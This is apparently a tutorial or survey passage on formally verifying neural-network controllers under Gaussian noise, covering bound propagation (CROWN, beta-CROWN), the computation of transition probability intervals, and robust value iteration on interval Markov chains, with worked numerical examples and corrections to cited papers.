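| CROWN, cell cut at 0 | [−0.25, 0] | 0.5 |

Cell B can stay a single state of the interval Markov chain after the cut, with the union of the two pieces' enclosures as its enclosure. Cutting inside the bound computation therefore adds no states, but it can remove only the error of the bounding method. The remaining spread of 0.25 arises because different points of B have different successors, and only a finer grid can reduce it. The grid cells to split are chosen during refinement, after the chain has produced its first probabilities.

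Both neurons happen to bend at the midpoint of B. In general, cutting a cell in half leaves one piece that still contains the bend. For a piece [−w, w] around 0, the optimised upper bound in the running example exceeds the true value by w/4, so halving the piece halves the error. The bounds are exact on pieces without a bend. With tanh, the bounds are not exact on any piece, but the gap between a chord and a smooth curve shrinks at least as fast as the square of the piece's width.

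Another option is to split neurons instead of the cell. The verifier treats separately the states where a neuron's input is positive and those where it is negative, and the neuron is linear in each case. Xu and colleagues point out that this can fail if the verifier makes neurons linear and then forgets the conditions under which they are linear. Splitting both neurons in the running example gives four cases:

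| Sign of x assumed for p | Sign of −x assumed for m | f(x) becomes | Range if x may be anywhere in B | States that fit both signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| positive | negative | 0 | 0 | [0, 0.5] |
| negative | positive | 0.5x | [−0.25, 0.25] | [−0.5, 0] |
| positive | positive | −0.5x | [−0.25, 0.25] | only x = 0 |
| negative | negative | x | [−0.5, 0.5] | only x = 0 |

Without the last column, the union over the four cases is [−0.5, 0.5], which is wider than the enclosure before the split, even though no neuron now needs an approximation. The last two cases contain only the state x = 0, where f is 0. Xu and colleagues use a linear program to detect impossible combinations. They prove that if it catches all of them, the search is complete, meaning that it eventually answers any yes-or-no question about the network's output.

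*Beta-CROWN* (2021) builds the conditions into the bound. The case f(x) = 0.5x assumes x ≤ 0, so −βx is at least 0 for any β ≥ 0. Adding −βx to f(x) gives the valid upper bound 0.5x − βx, which is 0, the exact maximum, when β = 0.5. A gradient method adjusts the β values together with the slopes, so the verifier no longer needs a linear program for every case.

Splitting neurons is the usual choice for image classifiers because they have thousands of inputs, and the computation needed to cut up the input box grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Controllers often have only a handful of state variables, so cutting the cell is practical, and each piece is still a box.

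*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) describes interval propagation, CROWN and alpha-CROWN as sound but incomplete methods, and adds splitting to make them complete. A loose bound leaves a yes-or-no question undecided, but in an abstraction it only widens some transition intervals. An abstraction therefore usually does not need completeness, and a few splits on the cells with the widest enclosures may be enough.

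### Bounding the controller alone or the whole loop

Many verification tools bound only the network, so its bounds must then be combined with the dynamics. How they are combined can matter more than the quality of the network bounds. *Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops* (Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan, 2023) discusses passing on only the controller's output range. This is fast and works with almost any system, but it allows any control in the range at every state. *A Toolbox for Fast Interval Arithmetic in numpy* (2023) makes the same objection to using a single bound on the control input. The bound x + u in [−1, 0.75] from the interval calculation is an example.

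A better way is to pass on the linear functions. Suppose the dynamics are linear, x' = Ex + Hu + v, and CROWN has returned A_L x + b_L ≤ u ≤ A_U x + b_U for the controller. Let H⁺ contain the positive entries of H and H⁻ the negative ones, with zeros elsewhere. Then

f(x) ≥ (E + H⁺A_L + H⁻A_U)x + H⁺b_L + H⁻b_U,

and the upper bound has A_L and A_U exchanged, and likewise b_L and b_U. The matrix in brackets combines the system's own motion with the controller's response before anything is evaluated on the box. Engineers design feedback to make this combined matrix small, so that deviations die out. Evaluating Ex and Hu separately throws that effect away. With lower slopes of 1 on cell B, the controller satisfies u ≥ −x − 0.25. The combined coefficient of x is 1 − 1 = 0, and the next-state mean is at least −0.25 throughout the cell.

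The remaining alternative is to treat the whole loop as one function and apply CROWN to x + u directly, as in the calculations above. For linear dynamics and the same slopes, this gives the same functions as the formula with E and H. The results can differ when an optimiser chooses the slopes. On cell B, the best slopes for bounding u alone are α_p = α_m = 0, which give its exact range, [−0.5, 0.25]. Adding x to those linear functions gives [−0.5, 0.5] for the next state. The best slopes for the loop are 0.75 and 1, which give a wider range for u, [−0.75, 0.625], but a tighter next-state enclosure, [−0.25, 0.125]. Optimising the bounds on the controller before adding the dynamics can therefore make the final result worse.

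With nonlinear dynamics, the bounding method also has to handle operations such as products and sines. A standard tool for products is the McCormick envelope, which uses the fact that the product of two non-negative numbers is non-negative. Suppose the control in the running example acted through a product, x' = x + xu + v. On cell C, x lies in [0.5, 1.5] and u in [−1.5, −0.5]. Hence (x − 0.5)(u + 1.5) ≥ 0 and (x − 0.5)(−0.5 − u) ≥ 0, which multiply out to

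−1.5x + 0.5u + 0.75 ≤ xu ≤ −0.5x + 0.5u + 0.25.

On this cell, CROWN gives u = −x exactly, so xu lies between −2x + 0.75 and −x + 0.25. Adding x gives a lower bound of −x + 0.75 and a constant upper bound of 0.25. The resulting enclosure is [−0.75, 0.25], which is the true range of x − x² on the cell. Interval arithmetic would give the wider enclosure [−1.75, 1.25].

*Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) bounds the neural barrier function and its gradient separately from the dynamics. It uses linear bound propagation for the barrier function and its gradient, and a first-order Taylor expansion with a guaranteed bound on the remainder for the dynamics, then combines the bounds with McCormick envelopes. Bounding the parts separately makes sense if a special-purpose bound on the dynamics is tighter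 than a chain of generic ones, or if the equations of motion contain an operation that the verifier does not support. The bounds should then be linear functions of the state, because combining plain ranges would lose the parts' shared dependence on the state, as interval arithmetic does.

In *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training*, Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak (2026) apply the verifier alpha-beta-CROWN directly to the nonlinear loop to certify a form of robustness to disturbances. Their certified regions are up to 78 times larger than those from the older approach, which replaces each nonlinearity with a quadratic constraint and solves a matrix inequality. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the bounding method, because they also trained the controller and a neural certificate for the task, but it does show that direct analysis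 works for nonlinear loops of practical interest.

The same scheme can handle actuator limits. A control clipped to [−c, c] equals −c + ReLU(u + c) − ReLU(u − c), so clipping adds a layer of two ReLU neurons to the loop.

### What current tools accept and return

Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, explain how to use this verifier for control problems. It combines the optimised slopes of alpha-CROWN with the neuron splits of beta-CROWN, and it can also cut the input box. The user writes the function to bound as a module in PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library. The module may contain any mixture of supported operations:

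- sums, products, quotients and powers;
- exponentials, logarithms, square roots and trigonometric functions;
- ReLU, tanh, sigmoid and other activation functions;
- maxima and minima, matrix products and convolutions.

The closed loop f(x) = g(x, π(x)) is one such module, whether g consists of equations of motion or is itself an NNDM. In one of the tutorial's examples, the next state is x + 0.1 N(x) for a network N with two hidden layers, and the verifier bounds it over all x in [−1, 1], which is the computation an abstraction needs for one cell. If the noise requires whitening, this adds two linear layers to the module.

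The input set must be a box, which grid cells are by construction. The module must return a single tensor (one array of numbers), so a user who needs several quantities joins them into one.

In its bounding mode, the verifier returns guaranteed lower and upper bounds on each coordinate of the next state, which together form a box around the post image. It can also return the matrices and vectors of the linear bounding functions, A_L, b_L, A_U and b_U. In two or more dimensions, these functions can give a tighter, slanted enclosure. Adams and colleagues construct one from the functions' values at the corners of the cell before computing probabilities.

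By default, the verifier keeps splitting the input box and tightening the bounds until it reaches a limit of 360 seconds. Running it on 10,000 cells one after another would take 1,000 hours. Li and colleagues show how to set a shorter limit or cap the number of rounds, and a cap of one round gives the plain CROWN bound. A graphics processor can also bound tens of thousands of boxes, such as the cells of a grid, in parallel.

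An interval Markov chain abstraction uses these bounds for one step at a time, starting each step from a cell of the grid, so the verifier never has to bound a long composition of networks. In reachability analysis, the enclosure after one step becomes the input box for the next, so excess width can build up in the bounds over the horizon. Excess width in the abstraction's bounds still affects its result through the adversary's choices at every step.

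If a network's bounds are too loose, retraining it is sometimes an option. The CROWN bounds are differentiable in the network's weights as well as in the slopes, so training can optimize for tight bounds directly. For a quadrotor moving in two dimensions, Li and colleagues report that such training produced a controller five times faster to verify than one trained on counterexamples. Retraining changes the controller, however, so any probabilities computed for the old one do not apply to the new one.

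## Computing the transition probability intervals

The next step uses the enclosure of a cell's noise-free next states to compute a probability interval for each transition out of that cell. The method expresses the landing probability as a function of the mean and looks for its smallest and largest values over the enclosure.

### The landing probability as a function of the mean

Suppose that whitening has already turned the noise into independent standard normal components and that the cells are boxes in the new coordinates. Write z for the noise-free next state in these coordinates, and [a₁, b₁] × … × [aₙ, bₙ] for the target cell. In terms of the error function erf, which every numerical library provides, the product formula for independent noise becomes

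g(z) = 2⁻ⁿ ∏ᵢ [erf((zᵢ − aᵢ)/√2) − erf((zᵢ − bᵢ)/√2)].

The two forms agree because Φ(t) = (1 + erf(t/√2))/2. In the running example, whitening divides by the standard deviation of 0.5, so cell B becomes [−1, 1]. A next state with mean 0 lands in B with probability erf(1/√2) = 0.683.

Minimising g over any set that contains all the means of a cell gives a valid lower bound on the transition probability, and maximising g over that set gives a valid upper bound.

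### Enclosing the means with boxes at the vertices

CROWN gives two linear functions, f_low and f_up, that bound each coordinate of the next state over the whole cell. At any point in the cell, the next state lies in the box between f_low and f_up. Adams and colleagues compute this box only at the cell's vertices and take the convex hull of the resulting boxes, which is the smallest convex set that contains them all.

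The hull of the vertex boxes also contains the box at every other point of the cell. Each such point is a weighted average of the vertices, and because f_low and f_up are linear, its box is the same weighted average of the vertex boxes.

For cell B with both lower slopes equal to 1, the bounds are f_low = −0.25 and f_up = −0.25x + 0.125. The vertex x = −0.5 gives [−0.25, 0.25] and the vertex x = 0.5 gives [−0.25, 0]. Their hull is [−0.25, 0.25], which is the enclosure CROWN returned for these slopes. With one state variable the hull is always an interval, so using it instead of an interval enclosure makes a difference only with two or more state variables.

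A cell in n dimensions has 2ⁿ vertices, and each vertex box has 2ⁿ corners. The hull can therefore have up to 4ⁿ vertices, which is 16 in two dimensions and 1,024 in five.

### The largest and smallest values on the hull

The function g is log-concave, meaning its logarithm is concave. Cauchi and colleagues prove this by showing that each factor is log-concave and that products preserve the property. Log-concavity affects the maximum and the minimum differently.

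Because log g is concave, any local maximum on the hull is also the global maximum, and a standard method such as gradient ascent converges to it. A numerical search usually stops slightly short of the maximum, so the value it returns is too low to be a guaranteed upper bound. Concavity also ensures that the tangent plane to log g at the stopping point lies on or above log g everywhere, and the plane's largest value on the hull is at one of the vertices. The exponential of that value is a guaranteed upper bound on g over the hull, and it approaches the true maximum of g as the search converges.

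The minimum needs no search at all. If z is a weighted average of the vertices v₁, v₂, … with weights λ₁, λ₂, …, log-concavity gives

g(z) ≥ g(v₁)^λ₁ · g(v₂)^λ₂ · …

The right-hand side is a weighted geometric mean of g(v₁), g(v₂), and so on, so it is at least as large as the smallest of these values. The lowest probability over the hull therefore occurs at a vertex, and evaluating g at every vertex finds it.

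For linear dynamics, the set of means is a polytope (a bounded shape with flat faces) determined exactly by the images of the cell's vertices, so the same two optimisations give the exact minimum and maximum. Cauchi and colleagues also derive an exact method that checks a finite list of candidate points. The maximum is at the target's centre if the polytope contains it, and otherwise at a vertex or at a boundary point where the gradient of g is perpendicular to the faces that meet there.

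They recommend the candidate method for fewer than four dimensions and numerical optimisation otherwise. In their two-dimensional test with 361 cells, the candidate method took 20 seconds in MATLAB and gradient search took 29 seconds in C++. With 2,601 cells, the times were 28,127 and 2,939 seconds. Both methods gave the same errors. The programming languages account for part of the difference in speed. The larger grid has 6.8 million pairs of cells, each with its own minimum and maximum, so even a fast optimiser takes a long time.

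### The box rule

Adams and colleagues enclose the hull in the smallest axis-aligned box to avoid an optimisation for every pair. The coordinates of the mean can vary independently within the box, and each factor of g depends on only one of them, so the minimum and maximum of g over the box are the products of its factors' minima and maxima, respectively.

In one dimension, the probability of landing in [a, b] with mean m has the derivative φ(a − m) − φ(b − m), where φ is the standard normal density. This is positive when m is closer to a than to b. The probability therefore rises until m reaches the centre of the target and falls after that, and it depends only on the distance between the two. This gives the rule for each coordinate:

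- For the upper bound, put the mean as close to the target's centre as the box allows.
- For the lower bound, put the mean at the end of the box that is farther from the target's centre.

Dutreix and Coogan had already proved this rule in 2018 for any additive noise whose components are independent, symmetric and single-peaked. Each bound takes two evaluations of the cumulative distribution function per coordinate, so the number of evaluations grows linearly with the dimension.

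Applied to cell B with means in [−0.25, 0.25], the rule gives:

| Target | Centre | Nearest mean | Upper bound | Farthest mean | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = [−1.5, −0.5] | −1 | −0.25 | 0.302 | 0.25 | 0.067 |
| B = [−0.5, 0.5] | 0 | 0 | 0.683 | −0.25 or 0.25 | 0.625 |
| C = [0.5, 1.5] | 1 | 0.25 | 0.302 | −0.25 | 0.067 |

The lower bound for staying in B, for example, is Φ((0.5 + 0.25)/0.5) − Φ((−0.5 + 0.25)/0.5) = Φ(1.5) − Φ(−0.5) = 0.625.

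### What the box rule loses

With several state variables, the box can contain mean next states that the loop never produces. For example, suppose the controller moves two state variables to their average, so the noise-free next state is (s, s) with s = (x₁ + x₂)/2, and the noise is standard normal in both coordinates. From the cell [−1, 1] × [−1, 1], the means form the diagonal segment from (−1, −1) to (1, 1). CROWN is exact here because the loop is linear, so the hull is this segment, but the smallest box around it is the whole square.

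Let the target be [0, 2] × [−2, 0], whose centre is (1, −1). The box rule places the mean at this centre for the upper bound and at the opposite corner of the box, (−1, 1), for the lower bound, although neither point is on the segment.

| Rule | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Convex hull | 0.107 | 0.228 |
| Box | 0.025 | 0.466 |
| Box, with the hull for the lower bound | 0.107 | 0.466 |

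The hull gives the exact range in this case, and the interval from the box rule is almost four times as wide. This example also shows why a search for the maximum needs the tangent plane. A search that stops at (0.2, 0.2) returns 0.221, below the true maximum of 0.228. The tangent plane at that point gives a guaranteed upper bound of 0.317, which a few more search steps would lower.

Mathiesen and colleagues compared the box rule with IMPaCT, a tool that runs a nonlinear optimiser for each pair of cells and integrates numerically by random sampling. On a four-dimensional model of a building's climate control, the mean lower bound on the probability of staying safe was 0.090 with the box rule and 0.174 with IMPaCT. On a robot that has to reach a goal, the values were 0.881 and 0.890, and on the car parking problem both were 0.213. Constructing the abstraction took 7 seconds with the box rule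 and 18 with IMPaCT for the climate control problem, but 1,137 and 919 seconds for a robot that also has to avoid an obstacle. The box rule is therefore not always faster, but its bounds are guaranteed, whereas results from random sampling contain sampling error.

### Grouping targets, and when to use the hull

Many targets share the same best and worst means. For every target entirely to the left of the box in some coordinate, the nearest mean in that coordinate is the left end of the box and the farthest is the right end. For targets entirely to the right, the ends swap. Only the grid slices that overlap the box need separate treatment.

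Adams and colleagues group the targets by their position relative to the box around the means. Suppose the grid has 100 by 100 cells and the box overlaps three slices in each coordinate. Each coordinate then has five cases: left of the box, right of it, and each of the three overlapping slices. The 10,000 targets fall into 25 groups, so the program searches for the best and worst means only 25 times. It still has to evaluate g for every target because targets in the same group are at different distances from those means.

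In their experiments, they used the box rule for all bounds except the lower bounds on targets that overlap the box, for which they checked the vertices of the hull. They found that this balanced precision and scalability well. Overlapping targets usually receive most of the probability, so a loose lower bound on them lets an adversary move much of it elsewhere. The lower bounds on distant targets are close to 0 under either rule. The last row of the table above shows the result of this compromise.

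The printed algorithm tests whether the union of the target and the box is empty, which can never happen because neither set is empty. The surrounding text makes clear that the test should use the intersection.

### The interval for the sink

The next state is either in the region S or outside it, so the probability of leaving S from x is 1 − T(S | x). The sink's interval therefore runs from 1 − max T(S | x) to 1 − min T(S | x), where the maximum and minimum are taken over all x in the cell.

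If S is a box, it can serve as the target in the box rule. In the running example, S is centred at 0. For cell B, the nearest mean is 0, which gives a probability of Φ(3) − Φ(−3) = 0.9973 of staying in S. A farthest mean is 0.25, which gives Φ(2.5) − Φ(−3.5) = 0.9936. Subtracting these probabilities from 1 gives the sink interval [0.0027, 0.0064].

If whitening has slanted S, Cauchi and colleagues maximise the sum of g over the cells of their grid around S and minimise the sum over the cells of their grid inside it. They propose to use the same optimisers as before, but these need a log-concave function, and a sum of log-concave functions can have several peaks. The sum is log-concave if the cells together form a convex shape, but a staircase of cells along a slanted edge does not, so a search could stop at a local peak. Applying the box rule to one box that contains S and one box inside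 S is simpler and always valid, but gives a wider interval.

### The complete table for the running example

For cell A, the means fill [−0.75, −0.25], which CROWN returns exactly. For cell C, the only possible mean is 0, so the lower and upper bounds are equal.

| From | To A | To B | To C | To sink |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | [0.302, 0.625] | [0.302, 0.625] | [0.006, 0.067] | [0.0064, 0.0668] |
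| B | [0.067, 0.302] | [0.625, 0.683] | [0.067, 0.302] | [0.0027, 0.0064] |
| C | 0.157 | 0.683 | 0.157 | 0.0027 |
| Sink | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

These numbers are rounded to the nearest digit. For its guarantee to hold, a program has to round lower bounds down and upper bounds up. For example, the exact lower bound for staying in B is 0.62465, so 0.625 is slightly too high.

The lower bounds in row B add up to 0.76 and the upper bounds to 1.29, so at least one probability distribution fits the intervals, as the definition of an interval Markov chain requires. The true distribution always fits them too. For example, from x = −0.5 the mean is −0.25 and the probabilities are 0.302, 0.625, 0.067 and 0.006.

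Row B depends on how the network was bounded:

| Bounds on the mean from B | To A | To B | To C | To sink |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic, [−1, 0.75] | [0.006, 0.683] | [0.157, 0.683] | [0.001, 0.625] | [0.0027, 0.1587] |
| CROWN, lower slopes 1, [−0.25, 0.25] | [0.067, 0.302] | [0.625, 0.683] | [0.067, 0.302] | [0.0027, 0.0064] |
| CROWN, optimised slopes, [−0.25, 0.125] | [0.105, 0.302] | [0.625, 0.683] | [0.067, 0.224] | [0.0027, 0.0064] |
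| Cell cut at 0, [−0.25, 0] | [0.157, 0.302] | [0.625, 0.683] | [0.067, 0.157] | [0.0027, 0.0064] |

With interval arithmetic, the chain allows a 16 per cent chance of leaving the region in a single step, although the true chance is never above 0.7 per cent. CROWN removes nearly all of this error. Better slopes and splitting the cell then narrow only the intervals for A and C. Those for B and the sink stay the same because their worst case is at the mean −0.25, which the loop actually reaches from x = −0.5.

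### Asking a solver instead of bounding the network

For linear dynamics with a ReLU controller, Sun and colleagues translate the question of whether any state in the source cell can reach the target with probability q into conditions that a constraint solver can check. Their method does not enclose the means.

A polytope is the set of points that satisfy a list of linear inequalities, one for each face. To land in the polytope with probability at least q, the next state must satisfy each inequality with probability at least q. For Gaussian noise, the resulting condition on the mean is the same inequality with the face shifted by a fixed distance, inwards if q is above 0.5 and outwards if it is below. The means that satisfy all the shifted inequalities form a new polytope, which Sun and colleagues call the augmented set. Any mean outside this set gives a landing probability below q.

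The solver then receives the source cell, the linear dynamics, the augmented set and an exact description of the controller. A Boolean variable for each neuron selects one of its two linear pieces. If no state satisfies all the conditions, q is a valid upper bound, and bisection on q finds a nearly minimal one. For a precision of 0.01, this takes seven queries per pair of cells.

A positive answer does not prove that the transition probability can reach q, because a mean can satisfy each inequality with probability q and still land in the target less often. For the transition from B to B, the two inequalities are x' ≤ 0.5 and x' ≥ −0.5. At mean 0, each holds with probability Φ(1) = 0.841, so the search cannot get below 0.841, although the true maximum is 0.683. The bound is much tighter for targets off to one side. From B to C, the method gives 0.159 plus the search precision. Because the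 solver treats the network exactly, this is much closer to the exact value of 0.157 than the 0.302 that CROWN gives with lower slopes of 1.

The method gives no lower bounds on transition probabilities, so the lower bounds must be 0. The upper bounds are still enough to compute an upper bound on the probability of reaching an unsafe state, which is what Sun and colleagues do. They tested the method on a robot that moves in a plane and steers by laser distance readings, with a controller of 32 neurons in three hidden layers. The bounds were tighter than those from the method of Lahijanian and colleagues at horizons of three, six and nine steps. They were also above the failure rate in about 10,000 simulated runs, and the gap grew with the horizon.

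The 32 neurons have about four billion combinations of true and false. A solver can rule out most of them early, but the worst-case number it must check doubles with each additional neuron. Linear bounds scale much better to large controllers and also give lower bounds.

### Noise that is not Gaussian or not additive

The product formula needs additive Gaussian noise, and the nearest-and-farthest rule needs symmetric, single-peaked noise. Skovbekk and colleagues drop both conditions by dividing the noise instead of integrating over the target. Let the next state be any function f(x, w) of the state and the noise w, and split the possible values of w into pieces. For each piece c, compute its probability and enclose Post(q, c), the set of next states reachable from cell q with noise in c. Then

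- the lower bound is the total probability of the pieces for which Post(q, c) lies inside the target;
- the upper bound is the total probability of the pieces for which Post(q, c) touches the target.

The theorem as printed has the upper bound sum over pieces that do *not* touch the target, but its proof uses the correct condition.

Any division of the noise gives valid bounds, but a poorly chosen one can give [0, 1]. For additive noise with independent components, Skovbekk and colleagues show that three pieces per coordinate are enough. In one coordinate, let the noise-free next states fill [a, b] and let the target be [a', b']. For the upper bound, the middle piece runs from a' − b to b' − a. For the lower bound, it runs from a' − a to b' − b. If the target is narrower than [a, b], no single noise value moves all the next states into it, so the lower bound is 0.

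For the transition from B to B, with means in [−0.25, 0.25], the upper bound is the probability that the noise lies in [−0.75, 0.75], which is 0.866. The lower bound is the probability that it lies in [−0.25, 0.25], which is 0.383. The interval [0.383, 0.866] is more than eight times as wide as [0.625, 0.683] because the method lets the starting state change with the noise value. The box rule is therefore the better choice for Gaussian or other symmetric, single-peaked additive noise.

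The difference is small when the cells are narrow compared with the noise. Skovbekk and colleagues compared their method with that of Dutreix and Coogan on a linear system with truncated Gaussian noise, using the same grid. The lower bounds on the probability of success differed by 0.0008 on average and 0.02 at most.

The method can also be exact for other forms of noise, for example multiplicative noise, x' = f(x)·w with w positive. Division then replaces subtraction, so the middle piece runs from a'/b to b'/a for the upper bound and from a'/a to b'/b for the lower bound. Suppose f(x) lies in [1, 1.2], the target is [1, 1.5] and w is uniform between 0.8 and 1.2. The upper bound is the probability that w is at least 0.833, which is 0.917, and the lower bound is the probability that w is at least 1, which is 0.5. The true probability equals the upper bound at f(x) = 1.2 and the lower bound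 at f(x) = 1.

The other tests include a three-dimensional aircraft model whose noise is a mixture of two uniform distributions, and a Duffing oscillator, a nonlinear system that can behave chaotically. The oscillator test took four and a half hours for a horizon of ten steps. *Learning-Based Shielding for Safe Autonomy under Unknown Dynamics* (2024) also computes next states for whole sets of noise values, for a model that combines a neural network with a Gaussian process (a statistical model that predicts a mean and an uncertainty). The paper's transition intervals include the model's error as well as the effects of the grid and the noise.

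Models learned from data often have Gaussian noise whose variance depends on the state. Mathiesen and colleagues therefore bound both the mean and the variance on each cell. Their printed formulas evaluate only the two ends of the variance range. This gives the correct minimum, but the maximum can lie between the ends if the mean is outside the target. For a mean of 0 and the target [1, 2], the landing probability is 0.023 with a standard deviation of 0.5 and 0.076 with a standard deviation of 5, but 0.161 with a standard deviation of 1.47. The probability peaks at an intermediate variance because the next state rarely reaches the target when the noise is small and usually overshoots it or moves the other way when the noise is large. If the target starts at distance d₁ from the nearest mean and ends at distance d₂, the peak is at the variance (d₂² − d₁²)/(2 ln(d₂/d₁)). Also evaluating the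 probability at this variance, whenever it lies in the range, gives a valid upper bound.

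## Computing safety and reachability probabilities on the interval chain

The table of transition intervals covers one step. Robust value iteration extends it to N steps by working backwards from the end of the horizon. Write L_k(q) for the lowest probability, over all adversaries, that the chain stays out of the sink for the next k steps from state q, and U_k(q) for the highest. With no steps left, both are 1 for every cell and 0 for the sink. For every cell q,

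L_{k+1}(q) = min Σ t(q') L_k(q') and U_{k+1}(q) = max Σ t(q') U_k(q'),

where the sums run over all states q', and the minimum and maximum run over all distributions t in the ambiguity set of q. The sink keeps the value 0 throughout. After N rounds, L_N(q) and U_N(q) bound the safety probability from cell q.

Reach-avoid problems use the same recursion with different fixed and starting values. Goal cells have the value 1 at every step, obstacles and the sink have the value 0, and all other cells start at 0 instead of 1. Jackson and colleagues use the recursion in this form. Their model also has actions, and they take the worst action as well as the worst distribution to get bounds that hold under every control strategy.

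### The greedy inner step

Each minimum is a linear program in the probabilities t(q'). No general solver is necessary, because sorting the successors is enough:

1. Sort the successors by their current value L_k, lowest first.
2. Give each successor its lower bound P_low(q, q').
3. Hand out the remaining mass in sorted order, filling each successor up to its upper bound before moving to the next, until none is left.

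For U_{k+1}, the order runs from the highest value to the lowest. When minimizing, the greedy result is optimal because no mass can be moved from a higher-value successor to a lower-value one that still has room. The procedure fills every lower-value successor before giving a higher-value one more than its minimum.

The order depends only on L_k, not on the source cell, so each round needs one sort for all rows. With m states, a round takes about m log m operations for the sort and at most m² for the rows. There are N rounds, and computing the upper bound takes a second run.

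Listing every corner of the ambiguity set is impractical when a state has many successors. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a state with 2k + 1 successors and identical intervals has (2k + 1) times "2k choose k" corners, or 3,879,876 for 21 successors. (The paper prints the intervals with the denominator 2k + 2, but the count is correct only for [1/(4k + 2), 3/(4k + 2)].) The greedy step finds the best corner after one sort and one pass over the 21 successors.

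### Two steps from cell B

In the last step, every cell has value 1 and the sink has value 0, so only the mass on the sink matters. The worst adversary maximizes this mass and the best adversary minimizes it. The three cells tie, and the table shows one optimal choice for each row.

| From | Adversary | To A | To B | To C | To sink | Safe for one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | worst | 0.625 | 0.302 | 0.006 | 0.0668 | 0.9332 |
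| A | best | 0.302 | 0.625 | 0.067 | 0.0064 | 0.9936 |
| B | worst | 0.302 | 0.625 | 0.067 | 0.0064 | 0.9936 |
| B | best | 0.067 | 0.683 | 0.248 | 0.0027 | 0.9973 |
| C | either | 0.157 | 0.683 | 0.157 | 0.0027 | 0.9973 |

With two steps left, the cells no longer tie. For the lower bound the order is the sink (0), A (0.9332), B (0.9936) and C (0.9973). The lower bounds in row B add up to 0.7605, which leaves 0.2395 to hand out. The sink takes 0.0037 and reaches its upper bound. A takes the other 0.2358 and reaches its own upper bound at the same moment, so B and C keep their minimum. The worst adversary's first move from B is therefore 0.302 to A, 0.625 to B, 0.067 to C and 0.0064 to the sink, and

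L_2(B) = 0.3023 × 0.9332 + 0.6247 × 0.9936 + 0.0666 × 0.9973 = 0.969.

For the upper bound, B and C share the top value. B takes 0.058, C takes the remaining 0.181, and A and the sink stay at their minimum. This gives the best adversary's first move, 0.067 to A, 0.683 to B, 0.248 to C and 0.0027 to the sink, and

U_2(B) = 0.0666 × 0.9936 + 0.6827 × 0.9973 + 0.2480 × 0.9973 = 0.994.

The loop therefore stays in S for two steps with a probability between 0.969 and 0.994, wherever in B it starts. Numerical integration gives true values from 0.986 at x = −0.5 to 0.992 for x between 0 and 0.5.

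Most of the slack is in the lower bound, and its only cause is that the recursion treats every arrival in A as an arrival at x = −1.5, where the controller is weakest. The first step adds no slack, because the worst adversary chooses exactly the loop's transition probabilities from x = −0.5. The pessimism about A recurs at each later step, and after ten steps the bounds from B are [0.739, 0.970].

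Cell B passes if the loop must stay safe for two steps with probability at least 0.95, and fails if the threshold is 0.995. At a threshold of 0.98, every point of B meets the requirement, but the bounds are too loose to prove it, so B is undecided.

### Why the bounds contain the true probability

Recall that p(x, k) is the true probability of staying in S for k steps from x. The soundness theorem has three hypotheses:

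- The cells cover S and overlap only on boundaries, which the next state hits with probability 0.
- The noise is drawn afresh at each step, so the distribution of the next state depends on the present state alone.
- For every cell q, every point x in q and every state q' of the chain, including the sink, P_low(q, q') ≤ T(q' | x) ≤ P_up(q, q').

Then L_k(q) ≤ p(x, k) ≤ U_k(q) for every k and every x in q.

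The proof is by induction on k. For k = 0, all three quantities are 1 on every cell. Now suppose the claim holds for k, and take any x in q. Splitting the integral for p(x, k+1) into cells gives

p(x, k+1) = Σ ∫ p(y, k) T(dy | x),

where the sum runs over the cells q' and each integral covers one of them. By the induction hypothesis, p(y, k) is at least L_k(q') for every y in q', so

p(x, k+1) ≥ Σ L_k(q') T(q' | x).

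The probabilities T(q' | x) lie in their intervals and, with the sink included, add up to 1, so they form one of the distributions available to the adversary. The sum is therefore at least its minimum over all such distributions, which is L_{k+1}(q). Reversing the inequalities proves the upper bound.

The proof loses precision at its two inequalities. One replaces p(y, k) by its lowest value on a cell, which caused the slack in the example. The other lets the adversary pick distributions that no point of the cell produces. Models richer than intervals can partly prevent this.

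Each hypothesis rules out a mistake. If the cells leave a gap in S, the probabilities of the listed states add up to less than 1, and the true distribution may be missing from the ambiguity set. If the noise persists, as a gust of wind does, the recursion for p(x, k) is wrong because one bad step makes the next more likely. The usual fix is to add the gust as a state variable. The third hypothesis fails if the intervals are computed at the centre of each cell. At the centre of A, x = −1, the loop leaves S with probability 0.023, which would give a one-step lower bound of 0.977 on the probability of staying in S, but the true probability from x = −1.5 is 0.933.

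The theorem depends on the noise and the neural network only through the intervals, so it does not require Gaussian noise or a particular kind of network. If the controller changes from step to step, the same proof works with a separate table of intervals for each step. Jackson and colleagues extend the argument to controllers that see only noisy measurements. Measurement noise can change which action the controller picks, but a minimum over all actions already accounts for any choice.

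### Requirements without a time limit

Without a time limit, the probability of staying safe is 0 under Gaussian noise, so only reach-avoid problems remain interesting. Value iteration for these starts at 0 on all cells outside the goal, and the values rise towards their limit. After k rounds, L_k is the lower bound on the probability of reaching the goal within k steps. It is also valid without a time limit, even if iteration stops early, since extra time cannot lower the probability of success. U_k bounds only the probability of success within k steps. The probability of eventual success may be higher, so if iteration stops early, U_k may not be a valid upper bound on it.

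A common stopping rule ends value iteration when no value changes by more than some tolerance, such as 0.000001, in one round. Consider a loop whose noise-free next state is always the centre of a region, with the boundary 5.5 standard deviations of the noise away. The state leaves the region with probability 0.00000004 per step, so it eventually leaves with probability 1. The first round of value iteration raises the computed probability of ever leaving from 0 to 0.00000004. This change is less than the tolerance, so the program stops and returns 0.00000004 instead of 1.

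Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2025) explain in *Solving Robust Markov Decision Processes* that value iteration generally converges only in the limit, and that nothing in the sequence shows how far away the limit is. The bounds need not settle in a finite number of steps, contrary to what Jackson and colleagues write. For example, a state that moves to the goal with probability 0.5 and otherwise stays put has the value 1 − 0.5^k after k rounds, which is never 1.

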